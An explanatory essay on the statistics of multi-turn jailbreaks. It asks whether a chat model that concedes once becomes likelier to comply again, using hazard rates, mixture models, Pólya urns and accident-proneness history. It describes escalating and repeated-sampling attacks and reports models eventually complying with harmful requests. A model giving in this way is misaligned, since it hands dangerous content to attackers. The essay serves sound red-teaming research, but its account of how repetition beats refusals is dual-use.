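# Does giving in once make a language model more likely to comply again?

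## What exactly is the question?

Companies train their chat language models to refuse some requests, such as those for dangerous instructions or for abuse of a particular person. People who want the prohibited content try to get around the refusals with attacks called jailbreaks, and researchers do the same to test the models. Some jailbreaks consist of a single message. Others run over many turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply, and these tend to succeed more often. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can operate software tools. The open model Qwen3-Next averaged 35.1 with single prompts and 72.7 with planned conversations, on a scale of 0 to 100 for how much of a task the agent carried out.

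One popular explanation, from social psychology, is that people who have agreed to a small request find it harder to refuse a bigger one. Perhaps a language model that has given in once is also more likely to give in again. A more mundane explanation is that the model was always likely to comply with some requests, and a long conversation gives it more chances to do so.

A user asks a chatbot to call him a jerk, and it declines. He asks it to call him a bozo instead, and it does. When he repeats his first request, it calls him a jerk. It is hard to tell whether the first insult caused the second.

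There is some experimental evidence that giving in once makes a model more likely to comply again. In *Call Me A Jerk*, a study they describe as preliminary, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk in 19% of conversations when simply asked to, and in 100% when first asked for "bozo". Since the direct request sometimes works without a softer insult first, the user in the story may just have been lucky the second time he asked, and his one conversation can't settle whether he was.

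### Transcripts, samples and judges

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed by training and don't change when people chat with it. Willison (2024) explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* that the input for each reply is the text of the conversation so far plus the user's new message, and that a new chat starts from nothing. Products with a "memory" feature don't change the weights either. They save short notes and insert them into the text of later conversations. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that keeps no state, so the programmer sends the full history every time, although a beta option now lets the company store the history for a few minutes. The programmer can also make up the model's earlier replies in that history.

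Anything a model "remembers" within a conversation is therefore in the transcript, the text it reads before each reply. This helps researchers, because they have the whole record through which earlier turns could affect later ones, and can copy, edit or delete it. By contrast, a spell of unemployment can change a worker's skills, savings and confidence, and an economist sees little of that.

The transcript contains the user's messages as well as the model's replies, though, and either can affect whether the model complies. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for a loaded opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves some accusation. The request either opened a new conversation or followed a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model had answered. The harmless exchange lowered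 compliance on all nine models, by about 18 percentage points in the pooled estimate. Since the models had conceded nothing in that exchange, a shift in compliance after earlier turns doesn't prove that a concession caused it.

A language model can reply differently to the same prompt because its replies are sampled. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and software draws one at random, then repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely words are picked. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the twenty replies did not all get the same label. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely word, 5 to 12% of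 prompts changed label between runs, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and noise in the labelling. Larger models also vary. For each of several commercial models, Jordan took prompts the model had refused once and asked each one four more times in new conversations. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model drew both refusals and other replies. It is therefore ordinary for a model to refuse a request and later comply with it, even when the second conversation does not include the first.

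A judge, who may be a person but is more often another language model, labels each reply as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance. In a refusal, the model declines the request or steers away from it. Compliance means the model provides what was requested, and partial compliance means it provides only some of it, usually with caveats or with key details missing. A concession is full or partial compliance with a request that the model would often refuse, so "bozo" probably qualifies and the answer to a factual question does not.

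Judges disagree on some replies. The two that Larsen used gave the same label 89.1% of the time, and for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with changing labels was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if two judges from different companies both labelled it that way, and showed them only the last request and reply so that earlier exchanges could not affect the label. Consistent errors are a worse problem for this question than random ones, because if a judge is always lenient about one kind of request, its leniency looks like a lasting property of the request.

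### State dependence and unobserved heterogeneity

Economists have faced the same problem in studying unemployment. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two possible reasons. Unemployment may change a person, making them more likely to be unemployed now than an otherwise identical person who kept their job. Or people may differ from the start in ways the data don't record, and last year's unemployment only indicates who was already more likely to be unemployed.

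Carried over to language models, the definitions are these. **State dependence** means that an earlier reply by the model itself changes the chance that it complies later. The comparison holds everything else fixed: same model, same new request, same earlier messages from the user, and a different earlier reply. If

Pr(yes now | earlier reply was a yes) ≠ Pr(yes now | earlier reply was a no)

under those conditions, there is state dependence. **Unobserved heterogeneity** means lasting differences between requests (or models, or attackers) in how likely compliance is, which the analyst does not see directly. When such differences alone create a link between earlier and later compliance, the link is **spurious state dependence**.

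Heckman explains the distinction with urns. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, puts it back and draws again, and red means that the event happens. If every urn has the same mix of colours, past draws don't help predict future ones. If the urns differ, a person who has drawn many reds will probably draw more, even though no draw has changed any urn. True state dependence needs a further rule, such as adding red balls to a person's urn after each red draw.

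The spurious kind can be very large. Suppose a model grants half of all requests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and its earlier replies have no effect. An analyst who cannot tell the two halves apart makes each request twice. The second try succeeds 82% of the time after a yes and 18% of the time after a no, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that the first reply strongly influences the second.

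Real requests do differ this much. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 45.9% of its replies to copyright requests and in 5.9% of its replies overall. An analyst can at least record a request's topic, though Larsen had to assign it afterwards by keyword. The trouble comes from the remaining differences among requests that look alike in the data.

State dependence can also involve an earlier refusal, and it need not favour the attacker. In Jordan's main experiment, the model first refused an inflated version of the request and then received the modest one. Compared with asking cold, this raised compliance by Anthropic's Opus 5 from 29.3% to 65.8% but lowered compliance by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.7% to 1.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, because the earlier exchange also included the user's inflated request. It does show that the direction of such an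 effect can't be assumed for any given model.

The answer affects how a developer can reduce later compliance. If concessions cause it, the developer can remove the concession from the transcript or restart the conversation. If the model was already likely to comply with the later requests, those changes won't help, and the developer has to make the model more resistant to the requests themselves.

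### Three further explanations

Two candidates would be hard enough to separate, but long conversations differ from short ones in other ways.

Asking repeatedly makes a user more likely to get what he wants at least once, even if earlier turns don't affect the model's response. If each request for an insult succeeds 19% of the time, a user who asks three times per conversation will get one in nearly half of his conversations.

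*Requests that change.* The user in the story did not ask for the same thing throughout, since "bozo" is a softer word than "jerk". In an escalating attack, which moves from harmless requests towards a prohibited one, the early messages may not ask for the prohibited content at all, so the attack can hardly succeed before the later turns. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *SoK* that the attacks with the most carefully organised escalation also produce longer conversations and more queries. When all of these rise together, we cannot tell from comparing finished attacks which one made them succeed.

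Many attackers, human or automated, read each reply and adapt their next message to it. For example, Talokar and colleagues' automated attacker receives a judge's verdict on whether the last reply was a refusal or merely fell short, and adjusts accordingly. The earlier reply then affects later success through the attacker's choice of words, while its presence in the model's context may contribute nothing. Holding the next message fixed separates this effect from state dependence.

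These effects are large in practice. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) split five published attacks into their components and ran them with equal limits on turns, retries and restarts. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and it changed again when the judge changed. With the limits and the judge fixed, most of the remaining variation came from the component that writes the prompts.

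### Three patterns that people take for evidence

Let T be the turn at which a conversation first succeeds. Cumulative success by turn t is the share of conversations that have succeeded by then, Pr(T ≤ t). The hazard at turn t is the chance of a first success at that turn among conversations that have not yet succeeded, Pr(T = t | T ≥ t). If 20 of 100 conversations succeed at the first turn and 16 of the remaining 80 at the second, cumulative success rises from 20% to 36% while the hazard stays at 20%.

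Both measures come from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies them turn by turn in a mild setting, where the "failure" is a model's first wrong answer under pressure from the user. Talokar and colleagues count whole attack plans instead of turns, and they give each harmful goal its own baseline hazard because some goals are harder than others.

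The remaining pattern is persistence, meaning that conversations with an early yes have more yeses later. The table compares all three patterns with each of the five explanations taken alone.

| Explanation | Cumulative success rises | Hazard rises | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dependence | Yes | Yes, if concessions accumulate and help | Yes |
| Unobserved heterogeneity | Only with repeated attempts | No; it pulls the hazard down | Yes |
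| More attempts | Yes | No | No |
| Requests that change | Yes | Yes, if later requests are easier or closer to the goal | Yes, if neighbouring requests are alike |
| An attacker who learns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rising cumulative success rate is almost no evidence that giving in once makes a model more likely to comply again. The rate cannot fall, since a conversation that has succeeded by turn three has also succeeded by turn four. A rising hazard, meaning the chance of success at each turn among conversations that have not yet succeeded, is more informative because neither fixed differences between requests nor plain repetition can produce it. However, changing requests or an attacker who learns could still produce it. A flat or falling hazard does not rule out an effect either, because the easy requests succeed early and drop out, which can hide a real effect of concessions on the rest.

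Persistence rules out only plain repetition. Its link to changing requests is the least obvious entry in the table, and Heckman illustrates it with an urn. After every draw, whatever its colour, someone swaps a random part of the contents. Draws close together in time then resemble each other, although the colour drawn has no effect on later draws. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), a work on repeated choices, lists real state dependence among the things that an analyst who assumes stable types would mistake for heterogeneity.

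### Does the conversation stop at the first success?

Most attack research stops at the first full success. The general procedure that Li and colleagues draw from the literature ends when the judge's score reaches a threshold, and Talokar and colleagues move on to the next task once an attack has worked. Such a record contains at most one full success, which comes last and so can't have influenced any of the other responses. The only concessions that could have done so are smaller ones: a partial answer, or compliance with an easier, related request.

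Some designs require the model to comply early on. Talokar and colleagues' attacker follows a plan in phases and moves to the next phase only when the model has completed the current one. Every conversation that reaches the third phase therefore includes two completed phases, so there are no third-phase conversations without earlier compliance to compare it with.

Other studies continue the conversation after the first attack. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked fifteen models with a first harmful question. They then asked ten follow-ups on unrelated subjects, whether or not the attack had worked, and asked follow-ups on the same subject only if it had. The related follow-ups succeeded 53 to 65% of the time on average, depending on the method of attack, and the unrelated ones 20 to 29%.

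The two groups differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the model's earlier compliance. The related follow-ups were used only for questions on which that model had already proved easy to attack, they asked for different things, and a different judge scored them. The unrelated follow-ups are more useful because they were asked after both failed and successful attacks, though the averages pool the two. Even in the unrelated follow-ups, the wording of the first attack stays in the transcript, and wording that got one harmful answer may help to get the next regardless of how the model replied in between.

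## Why does success rise with more turns even if the model is unaffected by them?

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time with a single message, and suggests that long conversations erode a model's defences. Repetition alone could produce a gap that large. If each turn had an independent 35% chance of success, 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of attacks would succeed within five turns.

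That calculation is too simple because it assumes all requests are equally easy. When requests differ, the same average success rate can lead to very different results after five turns. Easier requests tend to succeed earlier, so the hazard, which is the chance of success in conversations that haven't yet had a success, falls from turn to turn even if the model doesn't change.

### Asking again

If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that is about 60% after 90 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, without any attack. None succeeded with one reply per request, but with 100 replies to each, half succeeded at least once according to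 a judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

More attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a refusal for a success. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of refusals, it will find a false success in 63% of the requests that drew 100 refusals. A cruder judge in the same experiment, which only searches for stock refusal phrases, counted all 50 requests as successes, although some of the replies were incoherent. An informal reading by hand put the success rate at about 42%.

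### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 requests. Unknown to him, 50 succeed with probability 0.40 on every attempt and the other 50 with probability 0.02. He repeats each request, unchanged, until it succeeds, up to five attempts in total. The model has no memory between attempts, so there is no state dependence. The table shows the expected numbers, where an "open" request is one that has not succeeded before that turn.

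| Turn | Easy requests open | Resistant requests open | Successes this turn | Cumulative success | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 21.0 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 30.0 | 49.0 | 13.0 | 34% | 16% |
| 3 | 18.0 | 48.0 | 8.2 | 42% | 12% |
| 4 | 10.8 | 47.1 | 5.3 | 47% | 9% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 46.1 | 3.5 | 51% | 7% |

Cumulative success more than doubles between the first and fifth turns, even though each request is as likely to succeed on the fifth turn as on the first. The hazard, which is the share of still-open requests that succeed on a given turn, falls by two thirds because easy requests succeed sooner and leave the pool. The first turn removes 20 easy requests and only one resistant one, and later turns keep removing easy requests at a higher rate. Easy requests make up half of the open ones at the start and 12% by the fifth turn.

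If all 100 requests had the same chance of 0.21, cumulative success would reach 69% after five turns. A tester who extrapolated from the average would find only 51% and might conclude that the model had become more likely to refuse when pressed. The 88% calculated above for *AutoAdv* also assumes that every request had the same chance. If half of the requests had a chance of 0.68 and half a chance of 0.02, the average would still be 35%, but only 55% would succeed within five independent attempts. The observed 86% would then need further explanation, but we can't say whether this is the case without knowing how much the requests differed.

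### Why the hazard falls

Let p be a request's chance of success on each attempt, which varies from request to request. A request reaches turn t only if it has failed t − 1 times, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^(t−1). The hazard at turn t is therefore

h(t) = E[p(1 − p)^(t−1)] / E[(1 − p)^(t−1)]

where E means the average over all requests. The formula is simply the average of p among the survivors. A request with a high p is less and less likely to be one of them as the turns go by, so the average drifts towards the resistant requests.

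A little algebra gives the size of each step:

h(t) − h(t+1) = Var_t(p) / (1 − h(t))

Here Var_t(p) is the variance of p among the requests that reach turn t. At the first turn in the example, this variance is 0.19², or 0.0361. Dividing it by 0.79 gives 0.046, so the hazard falls from 21% to 16.4%. Since a variance can't be negative, the hazard can't rise, and it stays level only if all the requests that reach turn t have the same p.

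Engineers have seen the same effect in machinery. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how Frank Proschan analysed air conditioner failures on a fleet of Boeing 720 aircraft in 1963. In the pooled data, the failure rate fell over time, as if the equipment improved with use. Each plane's data were consistent with a constant failure rate, but the rate differed between planes. Barlow, Marshall and Proschan proved, also in 1963, that a mixture of groups with different constant failure rates always has a falling rate overall. The result also holds when the rate within each group is falling, according to *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021).

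With two constant rates, the pooled rate falls towards the lower of the two, which is 2% in the worked example. The same limit appears in *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015).

### What a rising or falling hazard can tell us

If the hazard for an unchanged request rises by more than random variation would explain, the requests' probability of success must have changed during the conversation, whether because the model made concessions or because the user kept asking. Random variation is a serious concern at later turns because there are few successes to count. In the example, the tester should expect 3.5 successes at the fifth turn, so six would not be surprising.

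We can learn much less from a falling hazard. Suppose every failed attempt in the example contains a small concession that multiplies the request's chance of success by 1.2. Over four turns, that chance rises from 0.40 to 0.48, 0.58 and 0.69 for the easy requests, and from 0.020 to 0.024, 0.029 and 0.035 for the resistant ones. Although this is real state dependence and affects every request at every turn, the pooled hazard still falls, from 21% to 20%, 16% and 12%.

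The second turn's hazard would exceed the first's only if each concession raised the chances by more than 28%. With the 20% effect, the hazard does eventually rise because the easy requests run out, but not until the seventh turn, when it goes from 5.7% to 6.0%. A study that stopped after five turns would miss this. Cumulative success after five turns is hardly more useful for detecting the effect, since it is 57% with the effect and 51% without it.

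Anyone who applies survival analysis to recorded conversations therefore has to allow for differences between requests before reading anything into a falling hazard.

### A continuous spread

Real requests vary in their chance of success, rather than having one of just two values. Researchers commonly describe this variation with the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and when a is below 1, many requests have a chance close to zero.

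The Beta distribution is convenient because failures change it in a simple way. If the chances of all requests follow Beta(a, b), then the chances of those that have failed t − 1 times follow Beta(a, b + t − 1). The hazard is the mean of that second distribution:

h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1)

Every failed attempt adds one to the denominator.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted Beta distributions to the results of independent attempts at 159 harmful requests. They used three automated attacks, two models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts per request in each combination. One of the attacks makes random changes to the letters of the prompt. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, its fitted values were a = 0.37 and b = 2.14. The formula gives a hazard of 15% on the first attempt,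 3.2% on the tenth and 0.36% on the hundredth. Even so, 92.6% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts.

The spread also affects which attack looks better. An attack that adds text written by a specially trained model did better than the letter-changing attack on the first attempt, where its fitted values (a = 0.16, b = 0.44) imply a 27% success rate. But its successes were concentrated on fewer requests. By the fifteenth attempt its hazard is about 1.1%, against 2.2% for the letter-changing attack, which by then had overtaken it in cumulative success. A comparison between a single prompt and a long conversation can reverse in the same way, even if the model doesn't change.

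Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to predict the results of many attempts from the results of a few. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, with N = 1,000, gave an average error of 12.0 points. This simpler method gives a request with no success in 100 attempts a zero chance of succeeding, when its true chance may be one in 500. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach as Feng and colleagues and fits a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts.

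Nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve fits passed a statistical check. The other three had too many requests with chances of success near zero or one, a pattern closer to the two-group example than to a smooth curve. Feng and colleagues also give a version of the model in which some requests can never succeed, so cumulative success levels off below 100%.

### How exponential curves average into a power law

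If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This probability falls exponentially, by the same fraction with each further attempt. Its average over many requests often follows a power law instead, falling by the same fraction with each *doubling* of the number of attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts at 128 mathematical problems and repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially as attempts increased. The power law appeared only in the averages, because some requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. After 100 attempts, a request with a 0.1 chance per attempt has almost certainly succeeded, while one with a 0.001 chance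 still has a 90% chance of having failed every time. After many attempts, the average therefore depends almost entirely on how many requests have such small chances.

They also proved that, for large k, the average failure rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−c) if the density of chances near zero is proportional to p^(c−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. A Beta distribution satisfies this with c = a. For the letter-changing attack, with a = 0.37, each doubling of the attempts removes about 23% of the remaining failures. The hazard after t attempts is then close to a/t when t is large, so the power law and the falling hazard describe the same pattern.

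One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed, so no large group of very resistant prompts slowed the average down, and its failures disappeared faster.

None of this requires an earlier attempt to influence a later one. The power law researchers reported for prompts filled with many example dialogues needs a separate explanation, because the number of examples in the prompt increases while the number of attempts stays the same.

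### Beta or log-normal?

Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law. It borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass. A refused request is like a particle in a valley that must get over a barrier to produce an unsafe reply. Part of the barrier's height depends on the request, and part changes with each random alteration of the prompt. The chance of success falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. If the average heights follow a bell curve across requests, the chances therefore follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

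If requests' chances of success follow a log-normal distribution, fewer requests have extremely small chances than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent of the apparent power law grows with the number of attempts. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand.

Biroli fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 prompts, then predicted the share of prompts that would still be unbroken after as many as 10,000 versions. On two open models from the Qwen family, the trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta distribution. The trap model still predicted better when a stricter judge was used. That check was necessary because, when people read a sample of replies from one of the models, they considered only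 14% of those flagged by the original judge harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter judge.

This is good evidence for the log-normal at very large numbers of attempts, at least on small open models. On the smaller Qwen model, the two distributions did equally well up to about 300 attempts. The choice between them will rarely matter for a conversation of five or ten turns.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) take a third position in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. If even the most resistant requests keep some minimum chance of success, the failures eventually shrink exponentially, and the hazard levels off at that minimum instead of sinking to zero. The worked example has such a floor, at 2%. Halder and colleagues saw this pattern when they added attack text to prompts for weaker models. Biroli attributes it to short lists of test prompts. Any finite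 list has a hardest prompt, and once the others have succeeded, that prompt alone determines the rest of the curve. In Biroli's data, the exponential part began later when the list was longer, as expected under this explanation.

The log-normal fits poorly at the other end of the spread, among the few queries that are unusually likely to trigger a particular output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a fitted log-normal greatly underestimated how common such queries are.

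All of these statistical models assume that attempts don't affect one another, so choosing the wrong one can produce what looks like state dependence. If an analyst fits a Beta distribution to the early attempts when the log-normal is correct, more of the late attempts will succeed than the fit predicts, and the language model will seem to be gradually becoming more likely to comply.

### Making sure that the attempts differ

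To measure the effect of repetition alone, a tester has to send the request as the first message of a new conversation each time, so that the transcript contains no earlier replies.

Attempts made in new conversations are not always independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that some of their own tests of 100 attempts had in effect repeated a single attempt 100 times. The attack always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had set the model's temperature to zero with a fixed random seed. The replies varied only because of small numerical differences in the software that ran the model. Each reply looked normal by itself, so nobody noticed the problem until the researchers counted the distinct prompts. They then raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

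As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median over requests, and dividing by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, and it was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their corrected main experiments.

Resending the same prompt may barely improve an attacker's chances if a filter screens prompts before they reach the model. Such a filter returns the same stock refusal every time it blocks a prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used one fixed prompt for each of 100 requests and sent it through a filter of this kind 100 times. Ten requests passed every time and 86 never passed. Further attempts with the same prompts for those 86 had almost no prospect of success, however many the attacker made.

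## Can transcripts alone tell the two explanations apart?

Transcripts alone are generally not enough to tell the two explanations apart. A process in which every reply changes the next one can produce the same sequences of yeses and noes, equally often, as a process in which no reply has any effect. When this happens, an analyst with one recorded conversation per request cannot tell which process produced the records, even with more records of the same kind.

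### Two processes with identical records

Suppose a user repeats one request throughout a conversation, and a judge labels each reply yes or no. In the first process, each request has an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. At every turn, someone draws a ball, with red meaning yes and black meaning no, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Every request therefore starts with a one-half chance of a yes, and each answer makes the same answer more likely on later turns. This process, called a Pólya urn, has state dependence but no heterogeneity.

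In the second process, each request has the same chance p of getting a yes. p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing in the conversation changes it. Statisticians call this a mixture, and it has heterogeneity but no state dependence.

The first reply is a yes half the time in both the urn and the mixture. After a yes, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of another yes is 2/3. After a no, the chance of a yes is 1/3. In the mixture, the chance of two yeses in a row is the average of p², which is 1/3, and dividing by the 1/2 chance of a first yes gives 2/3 again. The chance of a no followed by a yes is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, and dividing by the 1/2 chance of a first no gives 1/3.

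Longer sequences agree too. The table shows the three ways to get two yeses in three turns.

| Replies | Pólya urn | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |
| yes, no, yes | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |
| no, yes, yes | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | average of p²(1 − p) = 1/12 |

For n turns with s yeses, the denominators in the urn are 2, 3 and so on up to n + 1, which multiply to (n + 1)!. The yeses contribute the numerators 1, 2, ..., s and the noes contribute 1, 2, ..., n − s, in whatever order they come. Any particular sequence therefore has the chance

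s!(n − s)! / (n + 1)!

The mixture gives the same number, because that number is also the average of p^s(1 − p)^(n−s) when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The hazard, which is the chance of a yes on the next attempt among conversations that have had none, also falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 in both the mixture and the urn. In the mixture, it falls because the easy requests tend to get a yes early and drop out of this group. In the urn, every request starts out equally easy, and the hazard falls because each refusal makes the next one more likely. A falling hazard therefore doesn't prove that requests differ in difficulty.

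### Exchangeability

A sequence of replies is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many yeses it contains, not on their order. The mixture is exchangeable because the underlying chance of a yes is the same at every turn. The urn is also exchangeable, even though each draw changes its contents.

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti explains why the two coincide. It shows that any exchangeable yes/no sequence that could continue forever behaves as if someone had drawn a probability of "yes" once from some distribution, then tossed a coin with that probability at every turn. So for every such process with state dependence, there is one without it that produces the same sequences with the same probabilities.

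After a thousand draws from the urn, one more ball changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the share settles down. Its final value depends on luck in the first few draws, and across many urns the final shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Although all the urns start out the same, each ends up looking as if it had always had its own fixed chance of giving red. *A class of non-identifiable stochastic models* (1977) gives a similar result for events that can happen at any moment, such as accidents. If they happen at effectively random times, each record looks as if it came from a process with its own constant rate.

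The match also holds when the chances are not spread evenly. Heckman notes that a Pólya urn which gains the same number of balls after either colour is drawn always matches a mixture in which the chances follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues' Beta fit for the letter-changing attack, with a = 0.37 and b = 2.14, therefore matches an urn that starts with 0.37 units of red and 2.14 of black and gains one unit of the drawn colour each time. The successes and failures fit both equally well, so we can rule out the urn only because Feng and colleagues made their attempts independently.

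### "True" and "apparent" contagion

Statisticians faced this problem when they studied accidents in munitions factories. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) includes accident counts for 648 women who had worked on six-inch shells for five weeks. If all the women had faced the same constant risk, we would expect about 406 to have had no accidents and about 8 to have had three or more. In fact, 447 had none and 26 had three or more.

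Greenwood and Yule saw two possible reasons. An accident might change a worker's later liability to accidents, or workers might have differed in liability from the beginning. They thought both were probably true. They derived equations for the case in which each accident changes the risk, but the calculations were very laborious. A model in which liability differed between workers from the beginning was much easier to fit, and it predicted 442 women with no accidents and 21 with three or more. They also chose the shape of the liability distribution for convenience, since they had no evidence that favoured one skewed curve over another.

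Pólya and Eggenberger published their model in 1923. According to Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, Pólya, by contrast, began with an infected person who may pass on a disease. In his urn, drawing an "infected" ball makes further infected balls more likely. He also let a "healthy" ball make further healthy balls more likely, because the symmetry simplified the mathematics. This second rule makes his urn impossible to tell from a mixture. The resulting distribution of counts was the one Greenwood and Yule had already found.

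Coly and colleagues credit William Feller with pointing out the coincidence in 1943. Statisticians came to call contagion "true" when one event raises the chance of the next, and "apparent" or "false" when differences between people only make it look that way. Many had taken a good fit of Pólya's distribution as a sign of true contagion. Feller objected in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* that none of the distributions then in use could justify that conclusion. For example, the number of goals per game in football looks contagious, but this could be because scoring makes a team more likely to score again or because some teams are better than others. He expected both explanations to apply in most cases.

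Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, describes a 1938 report to the US House of Representatives that confused the two explanations. The report blamed a small group of accident-prone drivers. If such a group existed, the authorities could take away its members' licences. As evidence, the report argued that a driver's first accident affected his tendency to have another, which is contagion, not a lasting difference between drivers. It reasoned that the intervals between accidents did not follow a bell curve, but they wouldn't even if accidents were completely random.

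Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, tried to distinguish fixed proneness from a slightly generalised version of Pólya's model, in which a worker's risk depends on past accidents and on experience in the job. They expected the two to predict very different numbers of accidents per worker. Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalls their "little shock" when the predictions for a single year were identical. He calls this non-identifiability, meaning that one year's counts cannot show which mechanism produced them, however many workers are included. His remedy was to count each worker's accidents in the following year as well.

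A log that gives only the number of yeses in each conversation corresponds to a single year's count. The remedy corresponds to recording when each yes occurred, which usually adds information. It doesn't help with the strict Pólya urn, because the two explanations then give the same probability to every sequence of answers as well as to every total.

### Heckman's urns as conversations

Economists already disagreed about this problem when Heckman took it up. Edmund Phelps had argued that policies that briefly reduce unemployment also reduce it in the long run, because people who keep working keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that past unemployment has no effect on a person's later chances of being unemployed, so such policies would bring no lasting benefit. Heckman's four urn schemes cover the possibilities, and each has a counterpart in conversations.

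If the urns are identical and never change, the model grants every request with the same chance, say 30%, whatever has happened before. Real requests differ too much for this to describe a language model.

*The urns differ but never change.* When asked, the model calls the user a bozo 90% of the time and a jerk 20% of the time, and these rates are the same on every turn. The even mixture above is an example of this case.

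In an urn that changes with the draw, a red ball stands for complying and a black ball for refusing. All requests start with the same mix, but each time the model complies, more red balls are added, so it is more likely to comply again. A refusal adds nothing and leaves the chances as they were. Pólya's urn is the special case of a changing urn in which a refusal adds as many black balls as complying adds red ones.

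Heckman adds a variant in which the extra red balls stay only as long as the run of red draws lasts, and the first black ball removes them all. In a conversation, each consecutive yes would make the model more likely to comply again, and a single refusal would undo the whole effect. In another version, for jobs that are costly to enter, only the first red draw in a run adds balls. The first insult would then make the next one easier, but the second would add nothing. These differences matter to a developer because one refusal partway through the conversation would remove the effect in the first variant but leave it intact in the basic scheme.

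The chance that the model complies can change between turns for reasons other than its earlier replies, as when a chat drifts from jokes to serious matters and back. Replies close together then resemble each other more than replies far apart.

This last kind of heterogeneity is easy to overlook, and it mattered in Heckman's data on married women's employment from 1968 to 1974. The unrecorded influences on whether a woman worked faded over the years, and treating them as permanent led to a wrong estimate of the effect of past work. After he allowed for these influences, past work still had a substantial effect on women aged 45 to 59 but only a weak one on women aged 30 to 44. Methods that handled differences between women badly had greatly exaggerated the effect.

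### What breaks the tie

The order of the replies can help tell the two explanations apart if a yes and a no don't have equal and opposite effects. Suppose an urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains a red ball after every yes but nothing after a no. The sequence yes, yes, no has a chance of 1/12, compared with 1/9 for yes, no, yes and 1/6 for no, yes, yes. A refusal is unlikely after two yeses because the urn is three-quarters red by then. In a thousand three-turn conversations, we should expect about 83 with two yeses and then a refusal, and 167 with a refusal and then two yeses. A mixture of fixed chances can't produce that difference because it makes all three orders equally likely.

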